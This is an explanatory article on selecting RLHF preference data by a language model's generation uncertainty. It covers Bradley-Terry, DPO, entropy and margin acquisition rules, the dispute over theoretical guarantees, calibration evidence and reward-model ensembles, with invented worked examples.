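# Generation uncertainty as a way of choosing RLHF preference data, and why it has no rigorous guarantee

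## What has to be chosen when preference data are collected, and what would count as a guarantee?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A developer has the model generate two responses to a prompt and asks a judge which is better. The judge's answer is a preference label. With enough labels, the developer can adjust the model to produce more of what judges like.

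Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, call the need for high-quality human preferences a costly bottleneck, partly because clean labels require judges with some expertise. A developer therefore has a label budget, T, which is the number of preference labels the project can afford. The pool of possible prompts is usually much larger than T, so the developer has to choose which prompts to send to the judges and which two responses to show them for each.

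According to Das and colleagues, most implementations draw prompts uniformly at random from a pool, generate a pair of responses to each with an already fine-tuned model, and send every pair to a human labeller. Several groups have tried to improve on this random selection by choosing the prompts and pairs most worth labelling. One family of methods uses generation uncertainty, meaning uncertainty measured from the language model's own output probabilities. The reasoning is that a label should teach the model more when it spreads its probability over many different answers to a prompt than when it always gives the same answer. It is disputed whether anyone can prove that such a method works.

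### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

Judges compare responses because people are bad at rating things numerically. Stanford University's *Action*, a teaching chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, uses food as an example. It is hard to quantify the reward someone gets from a dish, but easy to offer several meals and see which one the person takes. Researchers usually assume that the choice depends on a hidden reward.

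The Bradley-Terry model makes that assumption exact. Write x for the prompt, a and a′ for the two responses, and r\*(x, a) for the hidden reward of response a. Then

$$P(a \text{ beats } a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the two rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either response. If they differ by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of choosing the better response, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%.

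The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the result, and we can't learn the absolute level from labels. The curve also flattens at both ends. When one response is far better than the other, nearly every judge picks it, so one more label adds little information about *how much* better it is. This flattening will complicate the proofs.

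The Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption about people's preferences that can be wrong. For example, it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Two ways to train on the labels

The older training route has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. This training uses maximum likelihood estimation, which here means minimising the log-loss. For each label, the log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the reward model's outputs, assigns to the judge's choice. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), so that its responses score highly under the reward model. A penalty with strength β discourages the language model from drifting far from a reference model,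 usually the language model as it was before this stage.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced a shorter route in 2023, direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning stage. The derivation takes a few lines. If π is the language model and π_ref the reference model, then the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,a)/\beta},$$

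where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another, and that difference is all Bradley-Terry needs. Substituting into the log-loss gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the judge preferred $a_w$ to $a_l$:

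$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer averages this over all labelled pairs and trains the language model on it directly. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref). If β is 0.1 and the trained model gives a response twenty times the probability that the reference model does, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3.

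A model in DPO training can therefore also serve as a rough reward model, so the developer can score a pair of responses before paying anyone to label it. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this to choose data, combining the implicit reward margin (the absolute difference between two responses' implicit rewards) with predictive entropy (the average negative log-probability of responses sampled for a prompt).

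### The active learning loop

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner has a say in which examples get labels. Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, separates two set-ups. In stream-based active learning the examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must take or leave each on the spot. In pool-based active learning a large unlabelled collection is available throughout, and the learner picks from it. Prompts for a language model usually sit in a dataset, so the pool-based set-up fits. For preference data it runs roughly like this:

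1. Draw a set of prompts from the pool.
2. Generate two or more responses to each with the current model.
3. Compute a score for every prompt or pair.
4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the judge.
5. Retrain on all the labels gathered so far, and go back to the start until the T labels are gone.

The score in step 3 is the acquisition function, and it must be computable without the label. Random selection uses the same loop but replaces the score with a random draw.

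Methods also differ in how much of the selection they base on the score. According to Das and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues (2023) select the prompt and one of its two responses, and draw the other response at random. Ji and colleagues (2024) select responses but not prompts, and Muldrew and colleagues select both prompts and responses.

The obvious acquisition function is the model's uncertainty, which Truong presents as the naive option. It is easy to apply in ordinary classification, where the model's output is its guess at the label and its uncertainty is therefore about the label. If a classifier gives one item a 60:40 split between two labels and another an 80:20 split, the 60:40 item goes to the annotator first. Uncertainty is more ambiguous for a language model, because the model outputs text, while the label is a judge's choice between two texts. A spread in the model's output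 probabilities is primarily uncertainty about what to write.

### Label noise and reward uncertainty

Even when the uncertainty does concern the judge's choice, it can have two quite different sources.

Label noise is disagreement or randomness in the judge's choice that further labels do not remove. For example, people asked whether they prefer tea or coffee will give split answers, and asking a thousand more people will not change that. Reward uncertainty is the extent to which the labels so far leave the reward difference between two responses undetermined, and more labels can remove it. Similarly, if two restaurants have just opened and no one you know has eaten at either, you cannot say which is better, but a few reports from friends might settle it. The textbook terms are aleatoric uncertainty for label noise and epistemic uncertainty for reward uncertainty.

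A sensible forecaster would predict 50% in both cases, so the forecast alone does not distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to keep several versions of the model that all fit the labels so far and check whether they disagree. If every version predicts 50%, the pair is noisy. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but a few more labels would show which half is wrong.

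Truong gives a standard score built on this idea, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average of the entropies of the individual predictions:

$$\text{score}(x) = H\big[\,\overline{p}(y \mid x)\,\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big[\,p_i(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here H is entropy, which is largest for an even split, and each $p_i$ is the prediction of one version of the model. The subtraction leaves the disagreement between versions. In the worked example on the slides, two versions of the model assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the same answer for one item, and 0.4 and 0.5 for another. The averages are 0.7 and 0.45. Plain entropy is higher for the second item, whose average is closer to an even split, but the disagreement score is higher for the first. The two reasonable-looking measures of uncertainty therefore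 choose different items to label next.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are noisiest when the two responses in a pair have equal rewards. Once the labels have established that the rewards are about equal, judges will keep splitting evenly, and further labels on that pair are nearly wasted.

### What a guarantee is

To prove that a way of choosing labels works, one first needs a measure of success. Das and colleagues use the suboptimality gap. Let $\pi_T(x)$ be the response that the policy gives to prompt x after training on T labels. The gap is

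$$R(T) = \max_{x}\, \max_{a}\, \big[\, r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,\pi_T(x)) \,\big].$$

The gap is the largest difference, across all prompts, between the hidden reward of the best available response and that of the response the policy gives. A gap of zero means that the policy gives a best response to every prompt. The measure is strict, since a policy that does well on 999 prompts and badly on one has a large gap. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), a theoretical comparison of the two training routes, uses a more lenient measure, the shortfall in value over a distribution of prompts, where a single rare failure counts for little.

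A guarantee is then a theorem that, under stated assumptions and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap after T labels is no larger than some expression that shrinks towards zero as T grows. The theorem holds only with some probability because the labels are random, and an unlucky run of them can mislead any method. The bound has to shrink because otherwise it would give the developer no reason to buy more labels. Assumptions are needed because if judges' choices bore no relation to a stable reward, no quantity of labels would help. A common assumption is that the reward is linear in frozen features, meaning that a fixed representation turns each pair of prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and only the d weights on those numbers are unknown.

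If the bound falls like 1/√T, as in the theorem Das and colleagues prove for their own algorithm, halving it takes four times as many labels. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* gives a similar result for RLHF trained on n comparisons, showing that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap contains a term of order Λ√(d/n). It also adopts a lower bound from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, which shows that no learning method can beat that order on every problem in the class. The coefficient Λ describes how well the dataset covers the problem. It depends on *which* comparisons the dataset contains as well as how many, so it is one place where choosing data carefully could help.

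Theorems in this area bound different quantities. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that most works on choosing preference data prove that the errors of the learned reward model diminish with more feedback. Bounding the reward lost by the policy takes a further step. To show that a method beats random selection, one needs both a bound for the method and a proof that random selection does worse under the same conditions.

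The other kind of evidence is a win rate. Researchers train one model on the selected data and another on randomly chosen data, have both answer the same test prompts, and count how often a judge prefers the first model's answer. The judge is often a proxy, a model standing in for human labellers. In one experiment, Das and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses to 2,000 test prompts. The advantage of a win rate is that it is measured on a real language model, without assuming that rewards are linear. But it holds only for one dataset, one model, one budget and one judge. It is also an average, so a very bad answer to one prompt barely changes it. If the method wins 60% of comparisons on film reviews with a few hundred labels, that doesn't show how it would do on medical questions, or how much another thousand labels would help.

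### The charge against the earlier methods

Das and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2024. In the abstract of the June 2024 version, they describe the work of Mehta and colleagues and of Muldrew and colleagues as "various heuristics based on generation uncertainty". They criticize the assumptions of Mehta and colleagues, which "are restrictive", and object that Muldrew and colleagues "do not provide any rigorous theoretical guarantee".

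In the body of the paper, Das and colleagues apply the phrase about generation uncertainty only to Muldrew and colleagues' method. They credit Mehta and colleagues with a proof that the gap decreases as labels accumulate, but object to its assumption about the shape of human preferences, which they say does not hold in general under the Bradley-Terry model.

The complaint is missing from the abstract of the conference version, which Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. That abstract says instead that most existing methods sample prompts uniformly at random. But others have since made the same complaint. *ActiveDPO*, a 2026 paper that proposes its own selection method, criticizes existing methods for either lacking a strong theoretical foundation or depending on restrictive assumptions about the reward. Its example of a restrictive assumption is a linear reward,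 which Das and colleagues also assume in their main theorem.

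## How do the heuristics based on generation uncertainty choose what to label?

Das and colleagues aimed the phrase "generation uncertainty" at Active Preference Learning, a method that Muldrew and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The method is a pool-based loop with a choice of two acquisition functions. Predictive entropy measures generation uncertainty in the plain sense. The implicit reward margin is nearly the opposite kind of score, because it is high when the model already favours one response strongly over the other. Muldrew and colleagues tried each score alone and then both in sequence. (Mehta and colleagues, whose method does have a proof, measure how much the output probabilities vary across copies of the model made with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.)

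### The loop

In each round, the model generates two responses to each of S randomly drawn prompts, and the judge labels the M pairs with the highest scores. Muldrew and colleagues set M to 128, so a budget of 512 labels gave four rounds.

The current model writes new responses in every round, so an existing dataset of labelled pairs doesn't help, and the judge has to be available throughout. This applies to random selection too.

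At the end of each round, Muldrew and colleagues reset the model's weights to their starting values and retrain it on all the data gathered so far, for 50 passes on one task and 70 on the other. The reset makes it easier to attribute a difference between two runs to the data selected in each. Retraining this much is expensive and only makes sense if labels cost much more than training, an assumption they state. They score each batch before the reset, so the model that scores it has learned from all the earlier labels.

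They also tried a version that uses less compute, with no reset and a single training step on the newest batch. Selection by margin beat random selection in this version too, on one task and with three random seeds (repeat runs with different random draws). They did not test selection by entropy this way.

### Predictive entropy

The predictive entropy of a prompt x under the current model π is

$$H(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(a \mid x)\big] \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid x).$$

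The exact value would require a sum over every response the model could write. The right-hand side is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over a few random samples instead. Muldrew and colleagues used n = 8 samples per prompt.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Computing the score from this sum requires no extra network and no change to the training procedure, which was one of its design goals.

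Because the score is a sum over tokens, it also grows with length. Suppose the model gives every token it writes a probability of one half. Each token then adds about 0.69 to the score, so responses of 20 tokens give an entropy of about 14 and responses of 40 tokens about 28. A prompt that leads to long answers will rank above one that leads to short answers, even if the model assigns each token the same probability.

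Muldrew and colleagues give two reasons why a label on a high-entropy prompt might be more useful. They cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) for the claim that predictive entropy is a well-calibrated measure of a language model's uncertainty. They also hypothesise that the implicit rewards are more likely to rank a pair wrongly when the prompt has high entropy. But they concede that entropy alone does not capture how well the model reflects the judge's preferences, which is the purpose of the training, so they introduce the margin to fill that gap.

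### The implicit reward margin and the hybrid

The margin compares the two responses a and a′ to a prompt:

$$m(x,a,a') = \beta\,\left|\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(a' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid x)} \,\right|.$$

Muldrew and colleagues call this quantity preference certainty, and they label the pairs where it is *largest*. They want pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, because DPO makes its biggest corrections on those. Nobody can tell confident mistakes from confident correct rankings before the judge answers, so they have to get labels for both.

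The hybrid method applies the two scores one after the other:

1. Draw J × S prompts at random, where J is 4 or 8 depending on the task.
2. Estimate the entropy of each prompt and keep the S prompts with the highest values.
3. Generate a pair of responses to each prompt that remains.
4. Rank the pairs by margin and send the top M to the judge.

### A small example

The table shows an example with three invented prompts, A, B and C, and money for only one label. The entropy estimate uses four responses generated by the model for each prompt, and the margin uses two of those four, with β = 0.2. All the entries except the two scores are natural logarithms of probabilities.

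| Prompt | Four sampled responses | Entropy | First response: current / reference | Second response: current / reference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −3, −3 | 2 | −1 / −6 | −3 / −2 | 1.2 |
| B | −22, −25, −26, −27 | 25 | −22 / −25 | −27 / −26 | 0.8 |
| C | −27, −28, −30, −31 | 29 | −28 / −30 | −31 / −32.5 | 0.1 |

For prompt A, training has raised the log-probability of the first response from −6 to −1, a change of +5, and lowered that of the second from −2 to −3, a change of −1. The changes differ by 6, and multiplying this difference by 0.2 gives a margin of 1.2. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the margin into the model's predicted probability that the judge will choose the first response, which is 77%. The same calculation gives 69% for B and 52% for C.

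The three rules each choose a different prompt from the same pool for the judge to label. Using entropy alone selects C. Using the margin alone selects A, which has by far the lowest entropy of the three. A hybrid that keeps the two prompts with the highest entropy and then takes the one with the larger margin selects B.

Before any training, the current model and the reference model are identical. In the example, the numbers on either side of each slash would then be equal, so every log-ratio and every margin would be zero. Because all the margins are tied, the margin rule's first batch is no better than a random draw, and the hybrid's first batch is an arbitrary draw from the high-entropy prompts.

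This fits what Muldrew and colleagues found. After the first 128 labels, they saw no discernible difference between the strategies, with win rates from 0.67 to 0.68 on one task and from 0.51 to 0.53 on the other. They give the same explanation, that the initial model has not yet learned anything about the judge's preferences. A first batch of 128 is a sixth of the largest budget they tested on the first task and a quarter of the largest on the second, so a substantial part of the budget goes to labels that the margin cannot help choose.

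### The 2024 experiment

The models Muldrew and colleagues tested were small even for 2024. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters had to continue a review in a positive tone from its first 8 to 16 tokens. (The paper's text describes a network with 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, but the parameter count and the download link match GPT-2 Large.) On TLDR, a collection of Reddit posts, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters had to summarise the post.

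Muldrew and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a proxy for human judges, both to supply the labels and to score the final models. Before choosing it, they had GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4's two labels matched more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5's only about 60%. They also shuffled the order of the two responses in case position affected the judge's choice. No human judged anything in the main comparison, so its win rates measure how quickly a model learns to produce responses that GPT-4 prefers.

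They repeated every run with nine random seeds and scored each model on 1,024 test prompts. The opponents in the win rates differ between tasks. On IMDB the trained model competes with its own starting version, and on TLDR it competes with summaries written by people, which is harder. These are three of the eight checkpoints:

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
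| IMDB, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IMDB, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TLDR, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The standard errors on these numbers range from 0.004 to 0.012. The margin's 6-point lead on IMDB at 256 labels is more than six times the standard error of the difference, assuming the runs are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Entropy is 2 points behind random selection at the same checkpoint and 2 points ahead on TLDR at 512 labels, but both gaps are smaller than two standard errors.

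The averages over all eight checkpoints give the same impression. Entropy leads random selection by about 0.6 percentage points, the margin by about 2.6, and the hybrid by 3.0. Filtering by entropy first therefore adds less than half a point to the margin's lead, and the gain is uneven. On IMDB, the hybrid is 2 points ahead of the margin at both 512 and 768 labels. On TLDR, it is a point ahead at two checkpoints and a point behind at the other two.

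These methods sometimes need fewer labels than random selection. On IMDB, the hybrid reaches 0.89 with 512 labels, slightly more than random selection reaches with 768. On TLDR, selecting by the margin reaches 0.58 with 384 labels, while random selection reaches 0.56 with 512.

Muldrew and colleagues also checked whether the margin rule found the pairs it was meant to find. They compared the model's predicted preferences with the judge's answers in the batches each rule had selected. The margin batches contained many pairs on which the model had been confident and wrong, while the random batches were spread fairly evenly over the range of predictions.

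They recommend using the margin alone, because the benefit of adding entropy was inconsistent and estimating it made the method more complicated. This matters for the dispute with Das and colleagues because entropy, the part of the method that best fits the description "generation uncertainty", contributed least in their own experiment.

### What the entropy step costs

Estimating entropy needs no labels, but it requires generating a lot of text. In one round of the hybrid on TLDR, the model samples 8 summaries for each of 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 prompts to estimate their entropy. The model generates these 65,536 summaries only to rank the prompts, and the round yields 128 labels, or one label for every 512 summaries. Collecting the full 512 labels takes four such rounds and 262,144 summaries.

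The margin rule needs only two responses to each of 2,048 prompts, or 4,096 per round, a sixteenth as many. Random selection needs only 256, because it requires responses only to the prompts that go to the judge. After the four rounds, the hybrid had a win rate of 0.59 and the margin rule alone had 0.60.

The stated settings for IMDB are even larger. Eight times 4,000 is 32,000 prompts per round, but the training set contains only 24,895, so each round must either repeat some prompts or stop at the whole training set. Even ranking every training prompt once, with 8 samples per prompt, requires almost 200,000 generations.

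Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. For the price of an hour of a medical specialist's time, a model with 805 million parameters could write a great many short summaries. But larger models and longer responses cost more to generate, and the developer has to pay for generation again in every round. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-tested the entropy-then-margin rule on newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and found that each cycle of choosing and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

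### What later papers did with the rule

Several papers from 2026 use the method mainly as a baseline, and they have changed it. Oh and colleagues stay closest to the original, keeping the two stages and still preferring the largest margins, but they estimate entropy from the same candidate responses that will form the pairs. This removes the separate round of sampling for prompts that pass the filter, though the model must still write several responses to every prompt it ranks.

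*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) includes entropy, the margin and the hybrid among its baselines and credits all three to Muldrew and colleagues. Its entropy baseline matches the original, but its margin baseline reverses the original rule and labels the pairs with the *lowest* margins, on the grounds that their ranking is most uncertain. In the example above, this rule would send C to the judge, while the original would send A. The hybrid is reversed in the same way. It also filters differently, keeping twice as many prompts as there are labels to collect, while Muldrew and colleagues kept 16 times as many on TLDR and 31 times as many on IMDB. *COACT*'s margin and hybrid scores are therefore not evidence for or against the original rules.

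CoAct, the method Xu and colleagues propose, chooses what to label by generation uncertainty, which it measures by agreement between answers. It is meant for problems with a definite final answer, such as school mathematics. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. If five of the eight end in the same number, that answer has a consistency of 5/8. CoAct then pairs a solution that has the most common answer with one that has the rarest, and provisionally treats the one with the common answer as better.

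In each round the judge sees 300 of these pairs. Half are the pairs whose most common answer has the lowest consistency. The other half come from problems that the model answers consistently but may still get wrong. Xu and colleagues find these by looking for problems that are far, in the model's internal representation, from those where the judge has already confirmed the answer. The model trains on the remaining consistent pairs without the judge's labels. It also writes new problems for itself, using confirmed ones as examples.

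Counting answers avoids a weakness of predictive entropy, because it treats two solutions with different wording and the same result as agreeing, and doesn't rate a solution as more uncertain for being longer. But it requires an answer that a program can extract and compare, which summaries of a Reddit post don't have.

Most of CoAct's lead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, comes from its additional training data. With Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, CoAct solves 43.6% of the test problems after four rounds, against 36.6% for entropy and 34.6% for random selection. When Xu and colleagues removed the self-labelled pairs and the self-written problems, leaving only the 300 selected labels per round, the figure fell to 36.4%, about the same as entropy. On MATH, which contains competition problems, this reduced version scored 11.95% and random selection 12.07%. On a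 set of physics problems it scored 13.5% against 9.6% for random selection, but that test set has only 156 problems, so the gap is about six problems.

Xu and colleagues prove that adding the model's own noisy labels to the judge's clean ones tightens a bound on the policy's shortfall, as long as fewer than half of the noisy labels are wrong. The theorem assumes that both sets of pairs are independent random draws from the same distribution of prompts. Selecting pairs by consistency breaks this assumption, so the theorem does not justify doing so.

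*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another variant, divAPO, which measures how informative the prompt and the pair of responses are at the same time, instead of filtering by one and then the other. It also accounts for how the prompts are distributed in the pool. A strict two-stage filter would discard prompt A in the example based on its entropy, without computing its margin, but a joint score could still keep it.

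The word "entropy" is also used for different measurements. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a label budget among people with different tastes. Its version of Muldrew and colleagues' 2024 method ranks pairs by the margin only. A separate baseline, called Entropy, scores the base model's uncertainty about which of two responses a particular person would prefer, whereas the entropy in the 2024 method measures uncertainty about the text itself. A result for one is therefore little evidence about the other.

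Other methods tend to estimate rewards or preferences and look for uncertainty in those estimates. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much a separate reward model's predicted preferences vary between pairs of responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty estimates to find pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *ActiveDPO* scores a pair by how the implicit rewards of its two responses would change with the model's weights, compared with the pairs already labelled. None of these methods favours a prompt merely because it has thousands of equally good answers and the model could write any of them.

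### What Muldrew and colleagues claimed

Muldrew and colleagues described their contribution as a "practical acquisition function" and claimed that it sped up learning and raised the final win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. They presented the reasons for the two scores as hypotheses and tested them with experiments. They did not bound the suboptimality gap or claim that either score must beat random selection under stated conditions.

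Muldrew and colleagues also did not claim to have measured reward uncertainty. Their suggestions for future work include a more Bayesian approach that would model epistemic uncertainty explicitly, and some way of keeping the pairs in a batch from being too similar. Das and colleagues are right that the method has no rigorous guarantee, but Muldrew and colleagues never said it had one.

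## Does uncertainty about what to write reveal uncertainty about what people prefer?

Uncertainty about what to write doesn't reliably reveal uncertainty about what people prefer, although the two can coincide. Predictive entropy depends on the probabilities the model gives to different texts, while reward uncertainty depends on how much the labels collected so far leave unknown about the judge's preferences. A prompt can be high on one and low on the other, as two invented prompts show.

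### Two prompts and one label

Prompt A is a request for a name for a grey kitten. The model generates one of eight names, each with probability 1/8, so the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats.) The developer already knows from earlier labels that judges like all eight names equally. A judge shown any two of them is equally likely to choose either, so the label teaches the developer nothing new.

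Prompt B asks for a reply to a customer who wants a refund after the deadline. The model grants the refund with probability 0.95 and politely declines with probability 0.05, so the entropy is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 = 0.20 \text{ nats}.$$

The model is nearly certain what to write. But suppose the labels so far don't settle which reply judges prefer, so that the reward difference is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks the refund with a probability of 88% in the first case and 12% in the second. The disagreement score gives the expected information from a label:

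$$H(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.88) + H(0.12)\big] = 0.693 - 0.365 = 0.328 \text{ nats}.$$

That is nearly half of the 0.69-nat maximum for a choice between two responses. One label raises the developer's confidence about which reply is better from 50% to 88%, and a second label that agrees raises it to 98%. The labels could also matter a lot for training, because if judges prefer the polite refusal, the model currently writes the worse reply 95% of the time.

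Entropy ranks A far above B, so a developer who selects by entropy buys the worthless label.

High entropy does suggest that a pair will contain two different responses, which is necessary for a label to be informative. Low-entropy prompts often produce the same response twice. On B, two random samples from the model differ only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). But the developer can check directly whether the two responses differ. Even with duplicates included, a label on a random pair from B provides about 0.03 nats of information on average, while a label on a pair from A still provides none.

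Questions of fact can have the same structure as prompt A. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them. A model that understands the question perfectly and picks one of the 74 at random has an entropy of 4.3 nats, twice that of prompt A. (Kadavath and colleagues use the example for the opposite problem, which is that a model guessing blindly would be right about three times in four and seem to know the answer.)

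### Longer answers and reworded answers

Predictive entropy increases with length, so a long answer can score higher than a short one even when the model is less uncertain about each token. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, contributes 10.5 nats, while an answer of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, contributes only 6.9.

Dividing by the number of tokens would put the short answer first, but it can make uncertainty about an important word look small. Suppose a 100-token answer about a contract depends on one word, "valid" or "void", and the rest is predictable. If the model gives each option a probability of one half, that choice adds 0.69 nats to the total but less than 0.007 nats per token. The judge will probably care more about that word than about the other 99.

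Entropy also rises when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model is asked who the first US president was, and it answers "George Washington" with probability 0.5, "Washington" with 0.3 and "It was George Washington" with 0.2. The entropy is 1.03 nats, five times that of prompt B, even though all the probability is on the same answer. Because of this kind of ambiguity, Kadavath and colleagues would not expect a model's probabilities to be calibrated unless it sees the possible answers listed before it chooses.

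Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, deals with rewording by grouping the sampled answers that mean the same thing. It adds up the probabilities within each group c and takes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{a \in c} \pi(a \mid x).$$

The three Washington answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. CoAct's consistency count is a simple case of the same idea.

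Semantic entropy still measures what the model might write. The eight kitten names are all different answers, so prompt A still has 2.08 nats and prompt B 0.20. Grouping can also hide differences that a judge cares about. Two summaries of a Reddit post may state the same facts, one clearly and one clumsily. Semantic entropy counts them as one answer, but the judge may strongly prefer the clear one, and the model may not have learned that preference yet.

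### What the calibration study measured

Muldrew and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues in an argument that depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right, so about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right.

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, first on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In this format the model's answer is a single token such as "B", so the probability isn't split among paraphrases. The largest models were well calibrated, but their calibration depended heavily on the format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

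They then turned to open-ended questions. In one test, the model wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, they trained the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using 30 sampled answers per question to estimate how often it did. In an appendix, they discuss entropy as a way to assess a model's knowledge. All of these tests concern factual knowledge, so a model could pass them all and still fail to predict which of two positive film reviews people would rather read.

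Even for factual questions, it's unclear how well the finding carries over to the models that Muldrew and colleagues used. Calibration improved with model size, and their two models are about as big as the smallest one in the calibration study. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) had earlier asked whether three models' probabilities were well calibrated on question answering, and found the answer to be "a relatively emphatic no". One of the three was GPT-2, the model family that Muldrew and colleagues used for film reviews.

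Preference training adds another difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. They found this unsurprising because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution, largely fixed the problem on several tests. In Muldrew and colleagues' loop, the model that estimates entropy has already been through rounds of preference training, though with DPO, so the effect may differ. They also sampled responses during training at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution and makes unusual responses even rarer.

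### Do high-entropy prompts produce more mistakes?

Entropy could be useful even if it doesn't measure reward uncertainty, as long as the two tend to rise together. The best case for using it is Muldrew and colleagues' hypothesis that the implicit reward is wrong more often on high-entropy prompts. This is plausible because, if a topic is rare in the training data, the model may be both unsure what to write and bad at telling a good response from a poor one.

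In discussing the selected pairs, they give no error rates for high- and low-entropy prompts. Their win rates are indirect evidence, and not encouraging, because entropy selection beats random selection by very little. One would expect a larger gain if high-entropy prompts had many mistakes that labels could correct.

A correlation between entropy and mistakes would also be hard to interpret, because two prompts can have the same average error rate even if labels would help on only one of them. On prompt A, any ranking of two names will disagree with the judge half the time. On prompt B, a model that guesses the direction at random will disagree with the judge 12% of the time if the guess is right and 88% if it is wrong, which also averages 50%. Labels can reduce the error rate only on B, where they can bring it down to 12%.

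High-entropy prompts could therefore produce more errors only because they have many answers of similar quality, in which case the hypothesis would be true but useless. A fair test would collect several labels for each pair, estimate how often judges disagree, and count only the errors above that rate.

### Ensembles of reward models

The alternative is to estimate reward uncertainty directly. If the reward is linear in frozen features, an exact formula, the confidence width, gives this uncertainty. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers usually train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels, with some randomness in the training, and select the pairs on which the models' predictions differ.

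Christiano and colleagues (2017) selected preference data by disagreement for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this method made better use of labels in around three quarters of those tasks.

Gleave and Irving tried the same approach on language and found no benefit. Their data were human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member of the ensemble started as a copy of a pre-trained model with 417 million parameters and a new, randomly initialised final layer, and trained on its own random half of the labelled data. To choose each pair to label, the method drew 16 pairs at random and took the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

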